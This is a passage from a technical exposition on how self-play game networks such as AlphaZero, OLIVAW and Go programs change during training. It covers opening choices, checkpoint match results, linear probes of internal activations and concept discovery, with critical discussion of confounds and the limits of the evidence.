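Part of the shift could come from the number of squares in each area. Four of the board's 64 squares are occupied at the start, which leaves 60 for moves. Four of these are corners and 12 are among the central 16 squares. If crucial moves fell at random, about 7% would be in the corners and 20% in the centre.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 early games have their largest drop at a corner, and that the other 400 drops are spread evenly over the remaining 56 squares. About 86 of those then fall in the centre. If corner captures later stop being surprising, the corners may get just the share expected by chance, about 67. Spreading the other 933 evenly puts about 200 in the centre. The central count more than doubles even though the network has learned nothing new about central squares. The later drops may also be much smaller, since every game has a largest drop even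 when the estimates are steady.

The positions also changed. If each map came from that generation's own games, later maps would reflect better games, with fewer corners lost carelessly. OLIVAW also sampled the first 20 moves of each self-play game from the search probabilities. Sampling sometimes picks bad moves, and most of the squares available early are near the centre. As play later in the game became steadier, a growing share of the largest drops could have come from the opening.

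The share of self-play games that had to continue to the end also rose, from 10% at first to all of them after generation 14. Complete games contain more late corner moves, which would tend to put more crucial moves in the corners on later maps and so work against the reported shift. But when a corner capture triggers resignation, no larger drop can occur later in the game, which favours the corners on early maps. The net effect is hard to predict.

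The amount of search doubled after generation 4 and again after generation 11. If the drops came from the search's evaluations, deeper search could detect the loss of a corner sooner even with the same network. If they came directly from the value head, search would still affect them indirectly, because it produces the training games and many of the value targets.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) measured this effect in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where solvers can calculate the correct value of any position. They trained AlphaZero with 32 to 512 simulations per move, keeping the amount of training data and the number of weight updates the same. More search during training generally led to more accurate values.

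Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, trained an Othello network with Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant of AlphaZero designed to learn from very few simulations, and increased the number of simulations during training from 2 to 200. The network's Elo rating rose by 276 points between steps 50,000 and 60,000, when training used the most search. Every checkpoint used 400 simulations per move in the test games, so the improvement was in the network. But when the number of simulations stayed fixed throughout training, 2 worked at least as well as 16.

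OLIVAW's learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, also fell in generations 4 and 11, close to both increases in search. If the map changed suddenly around those generations, the cause could be the search, the learning rate or more training. Repeating the run with only one of these changes would help separate these causes, but Norelli says such experiments would have cost too much. A single run also cannot show how much the map varies by chance.

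### A controlled test of corner value

To measure the value of a corner directly, a researcher could give the same positions to every generation and change only the colour of the corner disc. The test needs a few hundred positions with an occupied corner. Each would have two versions, one with the corner disc belonging to the player to move and one with it belonging to the opponent. For generation g, the corner effect is

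C(g) = average of [v(own corner) - v(opponent's corner)]

Here v is the value head's output without any search.

Changing the colour of a disc also changes both players' disc counts and often their legal moves. The researcher should therefore compare the result with that of recolouring a disc elsewhere on the board that has a similar effect on the number of legal moves. If recolouring the corner disc moves the estimate by 0.50 and recolouring the comparison disc moves it by 0.08, about 0.42 of the change is specific to the corner.

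Some of that 0.42 may come from neighbouring discs that the corner makes stable. A player can take a corner only by flipping a disc next to it, so no position from a real game has an isolated corner disc. The best test positions have a disc on the square diagonal to the corner and none on the two adjacent edge squares. An edge disc next to a corner of the same colour can never be flipped, but a disc on the diagonal square may still be flipped from other directions.

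Some of the altered boards might be impossible to reach in a game, and the network's estimates for them could be unreliable. As a check, the researcher could compare pairs of real positions that have similar disc counts and mobility but differ in who owns the corner.

A separate test would measure how early each generation of the network anticipates the loss of a corner. Every generation would evaluate each position in the same set of complete games, in which a player loses a corner. For each game, the researcher would find the move by which the estimate had fallen halfway and count how many moves before the capture it came. In the invented game, the late network's estimate has fallen halfway eight moves before the capture, while the early network's does not get there before the capture.

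The possible explanations predict different results:

| What changed between generations | Corner effect | Moves of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Corners became less valuable to the network | Falls | About the same |
| The network learned to anticipate their loss | About the same | Rises |
| Only the games used for the map changed | About the same | About the same |

More than one of these changes could happen in the same run. As with fitted weights, the researcher should also compare the corner effect with other effects, such as that of a gain in mobility.

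A lower average corner effect might also mean that the network has learned when a corner doesn't matter. Exact solutions would help to test this. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, using a modified version of Edax to solve positions with 36 empty squares, and published the program and data. Solving positions this early is slow, but ordinary Othello programs can play roughly the last 20 to 30 moves perfectly. A researcher could use one to separate late positions where the corner's owner changes the result from those where it doesn't. If the corner effect stays high in the first group and falls in the second, the network has become more selective about corners.

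The solver's answer is used here to sort the positions. It assumes perfect play, so it should not replace the value head's estimate when calculating C(g). Boige and colleagues point out that Othello, unlike the smaller games they studied, has no solver that is practical for every position, so this part of the test would have to leave out most openings.

Repeated training runs would show how much of any change is due to chance. Boige and colleagues trained each version of AlphaZero five times from different random starting weights and reported 95% confidence intervals across the runs. A similar experiment in Othello, with five runs, would take less than a week. Wu and colleagues needed about 379 seconds for each of the 300 rounds of AlphaZero training on one machine with four graphics cards, so a full run of 600,000 games would take about 32 hours.

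In these five runs, the amount of search, the learning rate and the share of completed games should stay constant. Five more runs could copy OLIVAW's changes to all three. If crucial moves shifted towards the centre only in the second group, the changes in training would be the likely cause. If they shifted in both groups, the corner effect and the moves of warning could show whether the networks had learned to assign less value to corners or to predict the loss of a corner in advance.

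## How move choices and match results change between checkpoints

Researchers can also compare checkpoints by the moves they choose and by their results against each other. Neither comparison requires a list of features or a definition of a crucial move. Explaining why one checkpoint chooses a different move or wins more games is harder.

### What a comparison by play measures

Moves can come straight from the policy head or from the search. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's chess openings using the policy head's raw probabilities. AlphaZero might play a different move after searching, but training keeps moving the raw probabilities towards the search's choices. Silver and colleagues had earlier looked at moves chosen with search, plotting the share of AlphaZero's self-play games that contained each of 12 popular human openings. AlphaZero played each of the 12 frequently at some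 point in training.

The share of games that reach an opening is harder to interpret because it depends on every move leading to it. If White begins with a certain move in 40% of games at one checkpoint and 10% at a later one, openings that start with that move become a quarter as common, even if the network's probabilities for the later moves stay the same. Comparing the checkpoints' move probabilities in the same position avoids this problem.

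Matches usually test the whole program, including the search. If a checkpoint's score s is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games, its lead in Elo points is

d = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 - s))

In AlphaGo Zero, a new checkpoint had to score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. A score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380. The lead measures how much stronger one checkpoint is than the other, but it doesn't show what the stronger one learned, such as how to attack or defend.

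### AlphaZero's first moves

White has 20 legal first moves in chess. Human players most often choose 1. e4, which moves the pawn in front of the king two squares forward, or 1. d4, which does the same with the pawn in front of the queen.

For about the first 25,000 of a million training steps, AlphaZero's policy head gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. The probabilities of 1. e4 and 1. d4 then rose quickly, over about 30,000 steps. Black's replies changed in the same period. Four standard answers to 1. e4 went from a combined probability of 20% to about 80% by step 60,000. Some preferences were brief. After 1. e4 e5, the probabilities of 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 both rose, but that of 2. d4 then fell almost as fast.

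McGrath and colleagues suggest that by then the network had learned the concepts it needed to recognise a good opening, because material and mobility began to influence the value head's evaluations at around the same time. The timing fits this explanation, but much else in the network was changing too.

The long flat start may have a simpler explanation in the search formula. While the value head gives nearly the same estimate after every first move, the search spreads its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. The policy head then trains on a target close to its own output, so it barely changes. The value head also learns little about the first move from games between near-random players. Once its estimates begin to differ, the search shifts its visits, and the policy head trains toward the new distribution.

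To measure how widely the probability is spread, McGrath and colleagues used entropy:

H = -Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of move i. Twenty equally likely moves have an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and a single certain move has an entropy of 0. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally likely moves with the same entropy, and this number is easier to picture than H.

| | Entropy at the start (bits) | Entropy at the end (bits) | Equally likely moves at the end |
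|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, first run | 4.32 | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero, second run | 4.32 | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero, third run | 4.32 | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Recorded human games | 0.33 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

The human figures run from games played between 1400 and 1800 to top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. Nearly all of the games from the earliest period began 1. e4, and players later used a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero changed in the opposite direction, starting with every first move and narrowing its choices as it trained.

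The difference is real, but the human and AlphaZero data measure different things. The human figures count moves by people, many of them experts who had studied earlier games. McGrath and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's history includes its time as a beginner and follows a single developing strategy rather than a community of players. If records existed of complete novices choosing moves with no teacher, human play might also begin with a wide spread.

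Entropy is also sensitive to moves that the network rarely chooses. If a policy gives two moves 40% each and divides the remaining 20% equally among 18 others, its entropy is 2.36 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two main moves had 50% each. The 18 unlikely moves, at about 1% each, contribute more than half of the 2.36 bits. Some of AlphaZero's remaining 2.8 to 3.0 bits may therefore reflect noise in its training searches rather than seven or eight first moves that it rates as good.

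Late in training, the network came to strongly prefer 1. d4. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the self-play games are quick and contain deliberate randomness. A move that does well in such games may not be the best in a slow game between careful players.

### When the preferred move depends on the run

The Ruy Lopez is a chess opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's two main replies are the pawn move 3...a6 and the knight move 3...Nf6, called the Berlin defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik used it successfully at the top level. Many now consider the two replies equally good.

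McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, with a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices) each time. After a million steps, the policy heads gave these probabilities:

| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

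Two of the four networks strongly prefer the Berlin, and the other two strongly prefer 3...a6. Someone who had only the second run might conclude that AlphaZero had rediscovered modern opening theory, especially since one of the runs adopted the Berlin quickly, after about 100,000 steps, while the first run alone would suggest that it had confirmed the older view. Averaging the runs would also mislead, because it gives 49% for the Berlin and 45% for 3...a6, a balance that no network shows.

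McGrath and colleagues take the split as support for the human opinion that neither reply is clearly better. That seems right, so a network can give one move a probability of 90% even when the two differ only slightly in value. The training loop helps explain this. If the search gives one move slightly more visits than its prior would suggest, the policy head learns a higher prior for it, and the next search starts from that prior. If each round multiplied the odds of one move over another by 1.2, two moves that started level would be at 97% and 3% after 20 rounds. The final probabilities depend on how long the small advantage lasted as well as how large it was, and in a close choice the initial advantage may be luck.

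OLIVAW's shift towards the centre comes from a single run, so it is unclear whether other runs would show it too. AlphaZero's early adoption of 1. e4 and 1. d4 was repeatable across runs, while its choice between the Berlin and 3...a6 varied.

### Corner sequences in Go

Go players begin many games with joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues recorded when AlphaGo Zero first played each of five joseki common in professional games, and how often it played them during three days of training. They also found the most frequent corner sequence in each iteration, a batch of 25,000 self-play games.

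After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequence was a weak corner move. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player plays on the point three lines from each edge in a corner that the opponent has already claimed. Professionals play this joseki too, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a previously unknown variation. Each of these was only the most frequent of many sequences, and none that Silver and colleagues plotted had a frequency above a few per cent.

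A similar pattern appears in Leela Zero, a public Go program based on AlphaGo Zero's design. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* tracks a simple reply to the 3-3 invasion that appeared about a third of the way through training. Its use peaked at about two thirds, then declined as another reply replaced it. A related forum post, *Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training*, describes the program abandoning an old-style version of the invasion and then, apparently, its newer replacement. Leela Zero also switched to a larger network during the project, so its versions differ in more than training time.

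A network can stop playing a joseki without forgetting it. It may have found a better move for one side, so that the sequence no longer gives a fair result, or the opponent may have begun to avoid the position where the sequence starts. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could give later checkpoints the position just before the sequence and compare the value head's estimates for the old and new continuations.

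AlphaGo Zero sometimes learned things in a different order from human players. Silver and colleagues show a game from 3 hours into training in which both sides greedily capture stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. But it learned surprisingly late how to handle ladders, a zigzag chase across the board that is among the first things human players are taught. A ladder can run for dozens of moves, and whether it works may depend on a single stone on the far side. A person can follow the pattern by repeating one simple step, but this may be harder for a network that has to evaluate the whole board in one pass.

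Agreement with human moves is also a poor measure of progress, because a checkpoint can become less like a human player and still become stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero's policy head picked the professional's move in 49.0% of test positions. A network of the same size trained on human games picked it in 54.3%, but was much weaker when both used search.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

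McGrath and colleagues took four checkpoints from a single AlphaZero training run and had each consecutive pair play 100 games. Kramnik, a co-author, studied these games before he saw the other results.

| Pairing (training steps) | Result for the later checkpoint | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 v 32,000 | 100 wins | The earlier one misjudges material in complex positions |
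| 32,000 v 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later one better understands king safety |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses as printed | The later one better judges which attacks will succeed |

The second result is a lead of about 363 Elo points. The third accounts for only 80 of the 100 games. The later checkpoint's lead there is about 263 points if it won the missing 20 games and about 85 if it lost them.

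Kramnik thought that the 16,000-step checkpoint entered exchanges that lost material, and that the 32,000-step checkpoint judged the value of pieces well but overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's, including sacrifices that paid off only much later. The 128,000-step checkpoint could accept such a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. He saw less difference between the last two in positional play and endgames.

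Kramnik's account agrees with the fitted formula, in which material also received weight before king safety. It is useful evidence because he was not working from that formula and could describe things that none of its features represent, such as a misjudged sacrifice. He was satisfied with how the 32,000-step checkpoint handled material, which seems to conflict with the fitted piece values, since they did not reach their usual levels until step 128,000. But he was comparing that checkpoint with a much weaker opponent, and search could correct many errors in the network's piece values by following exchanges to the end.

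The study's design limits what Kramnik's reading of the games can show. The games came from one run, and only he assessed them. Each checkpoint played only its neighbours, so a weakness that neither player could exploit would not show. Kramnik could also see who won. When one side loses every game, a reader naturally looks for a fault that explains the losses and may miss less visible ones.

### Do tactics come before positional play?

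In chess, tactics are short forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate. Positional play aims at slower advantages, such as better-placed pieces or weak enemy pawns. One could conclude from Kramnik's comments that AlphaZero learned tactics first.

If two checkpoints differ little in positional play, it could be that neither has learned much of it yet or that both already have. Tactical mistakes also tend to hide positional skill in match results. If a player regularly loses a piece by move 25, a slightly better pawn structure on move 15 will rarely affect the result. While such mistakes are common, positional understanding could improve steadily with little effect on the number of games won.

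McGrath and colleagues looked for further evidence by running matches from two sets of selected starting positions, one tactical and one positional. They ran 1,000 games for each set and compared win rates and Elo gaps, but regarded the results as circumstantial. The journal version of the study leaves these matches out of its main text.

Chance is not the main weakness. With 1,000 games, the margin of error on a score is about three percentage points at most. The bigger problem is that the type of starting position affects the number of draws. The following results are invented:

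| Starting positions | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 300 | 600 | 100 | 60% | 70 |
| Tactical | 600 | 200 | 200 | 70% | 147 |

In both matches the later checkpoint wins three times as often as it loses. Its Elo lead is twice as large in the match played from tactical positions, but only because fewer of those games are drawn. A researcher looking at the Elo gap or the win rate alone might conclude that the checkpoint had improved more in tactics.

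A game that starts from a quiet position can also turn into a sharp fight ten moves later, and a loss caused by a tactical mistake there would count in the positional match. Even a fair comparison of the two sets would show only which kind of position separated those checkpoints more. Finding out which skill came first would take several pairs of checkpoints from several runs.

Scoring individual moves would be a better test. Researchers could give every checkpoint the same positions, some with a tactical solution and others with a clearly better quiet move, and have a much stronger program grade the choices. Researchers have used constructed positions in a similar way in Hex. Two methods give reasonable support to the claim that AlphaZero learns about material first and king safety later. The claim that it learns tactics before positional play is little more than a plausible guess until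 someone runs this test on its checkpoints.

### Sudden changes and smooth curves

McGrath and colleagues compare AlphaZero's rapid adoption of openings to the sudden gains in ability that other researchers have found in language models. One objection is that a network learning concepts one at a time should improve in jumps, but AlphaZero-style programs often don't. AlphaGo Zero's rating, for example, rose smoothly throughout training.

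A smooth rating curve is weak evidence about whether a network learns concepts suddenly or gradually. Each concept affects only some games, and a network may learn to use it in simple positions long before difficult ones. Many small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders during training without an obvious step in its rating.

Sudden changes in move probabilities are just as hard to interpret. If a first move starts at a probability of 5% and its odds against the other 19 moves combined triple every 10,000 steps, its probability rises to 14%, 32%, 59%, 81% and then 93%. The curve is steepest in the middle, even though the odds grow at the same rate throughout. To support the idea that the network acquired a concept during the steep rise, a researcher would need to find a matching change in something else, such as the network's success on positions that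 require the concept.

The timing also depends on the training settings, so comparing two programs by step number makes little sense if their settings differ. The starting position matters too. In *WallZero*, Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026) trained networks for WallGo, a game in which players move stones and build walls on a 7×7 board. Networks that began with an empty board developed varied openings near the centre, while those that began with four stones already in place settled on a few patterns. Both groups had finished training, so the second group's narrower choice came from the starting position, not from a later stage of learning.

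## Finding concepts in the internal activations during training

Moves and match results reveal a concept only once it affects play. Researchers can look for it more directly in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each position. A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a concept, such as king safety, from the activations of one layer. If it predicts well on new positions, that layer holds information about the concept in a form that a linear model can use.

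### Training a probe on AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess network sends each position through 20 blocks, which are small groups of layers, before the policy and value heads produce their outputs. After each block, the activations form 256 grids of 8×8 numbers, or 16,384 numbers.

McGrath and colleagues probed these activations for 209 concepts, each of which a program can calculate from the position. They took 93 from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote the other 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they followed these steps:

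1. Choose positions from human games and calculate the concept's value in each. For most concepts they used 100,000 positions to fit the probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it.
2. Feed the positions to one checkpoint and record the activations after one block.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the concept from those activations.
4. Score the model on the test positions.
5. Repeat for every block and for many checkpoints, always with the same positions.

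The probe's prediction is

ĉ = wᵀz + b

where z is the list of 16,384 activations, w gives each one a weight and b is a constant. For a concept that is either true or false, a further function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This reverses the earlier regression: the concept is now the target, and the value head plays no part.

The fit chooses w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (ĉₙ - cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

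The sum runs over the N positions used for fitting, and cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights, and λ sets how heavily the fit penalises this sum. The penalty makes most of the probe's weights exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed while the probe is fitted.

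The probe is deliberately simple. A large neural network used as the probe could compute from the pieces' locations alone whether a queen was under attack, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero.

For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 - Σ (cₘ - ĉₘ)² / Σ (cₘ - c̄)²

Both sums run over the test positions, and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Suppose the true values in four positions are 2, 0, -2 and 0, and the probe predicts 1.5, 0.5, -1 and 0. The squared errors add up to 1.5. Always guessing the average, which is 0, would give 8, so r² is 1 - 1.5/8, or 0.81.

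For true-or-false concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false examples and scored each probe as twice its accuracy minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8, and random guessing scores 0.

### Controls and how to read the plots

The board position already determines the value of each of these concepts, so the network can only rearrange the information into a form that a simple model can use. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw input. If a probe scores 0.1 on the input and 0.8 after block 10, most of the higher score is due to the computation in the first ten blocks.

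Their other control replaced the concept with random numbers. Since these numbers are unrelated to the position, a probe should score about zero on new positions. A clearly higher score would point to a fault in the method.

A network with random weights may already make a concept easier to predict, and neither control rules this out. Such a network turns the 7,616 numbers of the input into 16,384 activations, so the probe has more values to use. The earliest checkpoint is therefore also a useful baseline.

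McGrath and colleagues show the scores in what they call what-when-where plots. Each plot covers one concept, with the block along one axis and the training step along the other. This table shows invented r² scores for one concept in the same way:

| Training step | Input | Block 5 | Block 10 | Block 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 32,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
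| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The block 5 column shows that the concept became much more accessible during training. The bottom row shows that, in the trained network, it is most accessible around block 5 and less accessible in later blocks. The input column never changes because the raw input is the same at every checkpoint.

### What appears, when and where

Many concepts became easier to predict starting at about 32,000 training steps. One example is Stockfish 8's total score, which combines material, king safety, mobility and other terms. Probes predicted it very poorly at first, and their accuracy began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, r² was above 0.75 from block 10, and it levelled off at around 128,000 steps.

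The timing roughly matches the changes in the fitted formula and in AlphaZero's openings, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one method. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this was a critical period in which the network acquired knowledge rapidly.

The plots also show that probe scores for checks, queen captures and threats rise over the first several blocks, as the information becomes more accessible. This fits the network's design, because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. Information about a bishop in one corner needs several layers to reach the opposite corner, so a probe on an early block can detect a nearby attack but may miss one from across the board.

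One of the concepts is whether the opponent could checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Its score rises through the network's layers, so a single pass, with no search, seems to include some calculation of the opponent's next move.

In well-trained networks, the scores for three other concepts (threats, material and imbalance, as Stockfish defines them) peak in an early block and then fall sharply. The later blocks may discard this information after using it, or they may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Someone who probed only the last block could wrongly conclude that the network had never calculated it.

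By contrast, a simpler measure of material, the difference between the two sides using the usual piece values, became easier for McGrath and colleagues to predict in later blocks. The later blocks may therefore keep information about who is ahead in material but lose Stockfish's adjustments for where the pieces stand.

Some concepts had low scores everywhere. Many of these involved pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop.

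McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second training run and found very similar plots. Two runs are too few to measure how much the timing varies, but the similarity suggests that the order in which information becomes accessible varies less between runs than AlphaZero's reply to the Ruy Lopez does.

### When the probe disagrees with Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors of the probe that predicted Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the final network. They took the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

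Many of these positions were probably halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish extends its search until an exchange is over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network does need to account for it. The probe apparently picked up this information even though it was trained to predict Stockfish's score.

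McGrath and colleagues report that they found these errors in the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried, without adjusting the cutoff, so they did not select the example for its success. They expect many errors in other probes to be failures of the probe itself.

### What high and low scores can show

A high probe score doesn't prove that the network learned the concept during training. Probes could predict each side's piece count at every checkpoint, and even from the raw input, because the input shows where all the pieces are.

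Being able to read a concept from the activations with a linear model doesn't prove that the network uses it. The policy head needs the locations of the pieces to choose legal moves, so this information has to pass through all the blocks. Any concept that a linear model can calculate from it may remain readable at the end of the network, whether or not the concept affects the network's evaluation.

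The probe may also rely on something that usually accompanies the concept. In the earlier Othello example, where there were three stable discs for every corner, a probe could predict the number of corners perfectly from activations that encoded only the number of stable discs.

The result for Stockfish's total score has a similar weakness. Stockfish and AlphaZero both estimate who is winning, so their evaluations should agree in many positions even if they calculate them differently. An r² of 0.75 is good evidence that AlphaZero's activations contain a similar overall evaluation, but much weaker evidence that AlphaZero calculates it from the same components.

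In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Reykjavík University, 2024), Pálsson compared probe scores with measures of how important each concept was to the network and found that the two were only moderately correlated. A ranking of concepts by probe score is therefore a poor guide to which ones matter most in the network's evaluation. To determine that, researchers need other evidence, such as tests on positions constructed to require a concept, which they have used in Hex, or direct changes to the activations.

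A low score is just as hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a grid of activations that marks the opponent's queen whenever a player can capture it. The grid contains all the information needed to detect the concept, but the queen may be on any of 64 squares. The penalty on weights may restrict the probe to the squares where captures are most common, so that it misses captures on the others.

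This problem occurs with the difference in material between the two sides. The difference is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so a linear model without a penalty could calculate it exactly from the raw input, but the probes could predict it only after AlphaZero had trained. One likely reason is that the two sides usually have almost equal material, so a useful prediction has to count nearly every piece. Each side's own total is easier to predict because it falls steadily during the game and can be roughly estimated from a few squares.

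Low scores can also occur when a network and Stockfish weigh the same features differently. For example, Stockfish's threat score depends on both the threats on the board and the weight it gives each one, so a network could detect every threat and still get a low score.

No single value of r² marks the point where a network has acquired a concept. A sharp rise between two checkpoints is more informative than the value at either one. The probing method and the positions are the same at both checkpoints, so the rise must come from a change in the activations.

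### Networks that learned in other ways

A concept that can be read from a self-play network may not come from self-play. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) compared a Go network that learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, which learned by reinforcement learning in a similar way to AlphaGo Zero.

The researchers took some of their concepts from written comments. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had annotated for other players, and trained probes to predict from the board position whether its comment contained a particular Go term. They tested 30 Go terms and 60 control words. They also wrote rules to detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders directly.

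The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Reinforcement-learning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
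| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | towards the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across all the words. Go terms were easier to predict than control words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design. In both trained networks, the four patterns were most accessible in early layers and the words in later ones.

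The two networks may well represent Go in similar ways, but the correlation could also arise because some words are easier to predict than others. "Up" has many ordinary meanings, so it is hard to predict in a comment from any network. "Pincer" refers to a simple corner pattern and should be easy for both. Even the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, probably because it tends to appear with certain Go concepts. Comparing each word's scores with those from untrained versions of the same networks would show how much of the similarity came from training.

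The imitation network was only about as strong as a good amateur, so similar probe scores don't imply similar playing strength. Finding a concept in AlphaZero also isn't evidence that only self-play could have produced it.

Another comparison uses positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a transformer with 270 million weights. The network plays standard chess well without search but is much weaker at Chess960. It did not learn by self-play, so the results don't apply directly to AlphaZero.

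Lomasov and colleagues tested six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for knights). They trained sparse probes on standard positions from an existing set of puzzles, then tested them on 240 positions that experts had chosen from Chess960 games and labelled. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre.

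The paper describes the overall drop as 10-20% and concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns. Its detailed results show smaller drops, between about 1.5 and 12 percentage points across three kinds of probe. The drop might also come from the probes, which could have learned features that accompany a concept only in standard positions. Training new probes on Chess960 positions didn't solve the problem, but this is a weak test because it used only 40 positions per concept.

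Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70-85% in the early layers to 50-65% by layer 15 of 18. Threats and material similarly become harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers. In both networks, a concept that is hard to read in late layers may still have contributed to the output.

### Finding concepts without labels

Every probe so far needed a person to define the concept first. McGrath and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't require this. It approximates the activations at each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns, or factors. They computed 36 factors for each of the 20 blocks, or 720 in total. They found some easy to interpret, such as one in block 3 that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but could not explain most of the factors in later blocks.

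In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players might not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can teach to another player or program, and represented it as a direction in one layer's activations.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) began by comparing the final AlphaZero network with a checkpoint from step 512,000. The checkpoint was 75 Elo points weaker, so the final network would be expected to score about 61% against it. From 1,308 AlphaZero games, they kept the 3,974 positions in which the two versions preferred different moves. These positions are likely to involve something the network learned late.

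However, some of the disagreements may not reflect new knowledge, because the choice between two nearly equal moves can depend on chance. The next step reduces this problem by using only positions where the search finds a clear difference between two continuations.

For each selected position, the search supplies the line of play it prefers and an inferior line. Schut and colleagues required the inferior line to have a value at least 0.20 lower, at least 10% fewer visits, or both. They then looked for a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation, that

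minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the inferior line. The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. T is 5 or 10 moves, counting each player's move separately. Minimising ‖v‖₁ again favours a vector with few non-zero weights. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the calculation needs a minimum margin between the two sides.)

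Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values 0.2 and 0.9 in the preferred line and 0.4 and 0.3 in the inferior one. The vector (0, 1) satisfies the condition because 0.9 is greater than 0.3, but (1, 0) does not because 0.2 is less than 0.4. In the real calculation, the vector has to separate the preferred line from several inferior ones at every step. If the plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

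Nobody has to name the concept, but as a check, Schut and colleagues also used their method on labelled concepts. In the last layer before the two heads separate, the inequalities held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, and for 76% when the concepts came from Stockfish.

### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

A vector that separates the lines in one position may not generalize to others. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could help a weaker network. They collected positions where the vector again separated the preferred line from an inferior one, and set some aside for testing. For the weaker network, the student, they chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero's top move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions.

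They trained this student to reproduce AlphaZero's move probabilities on the remaining positions, then counted how often it chose AlphaZero's move on the test positions. They kept a concept only if training on its positions helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

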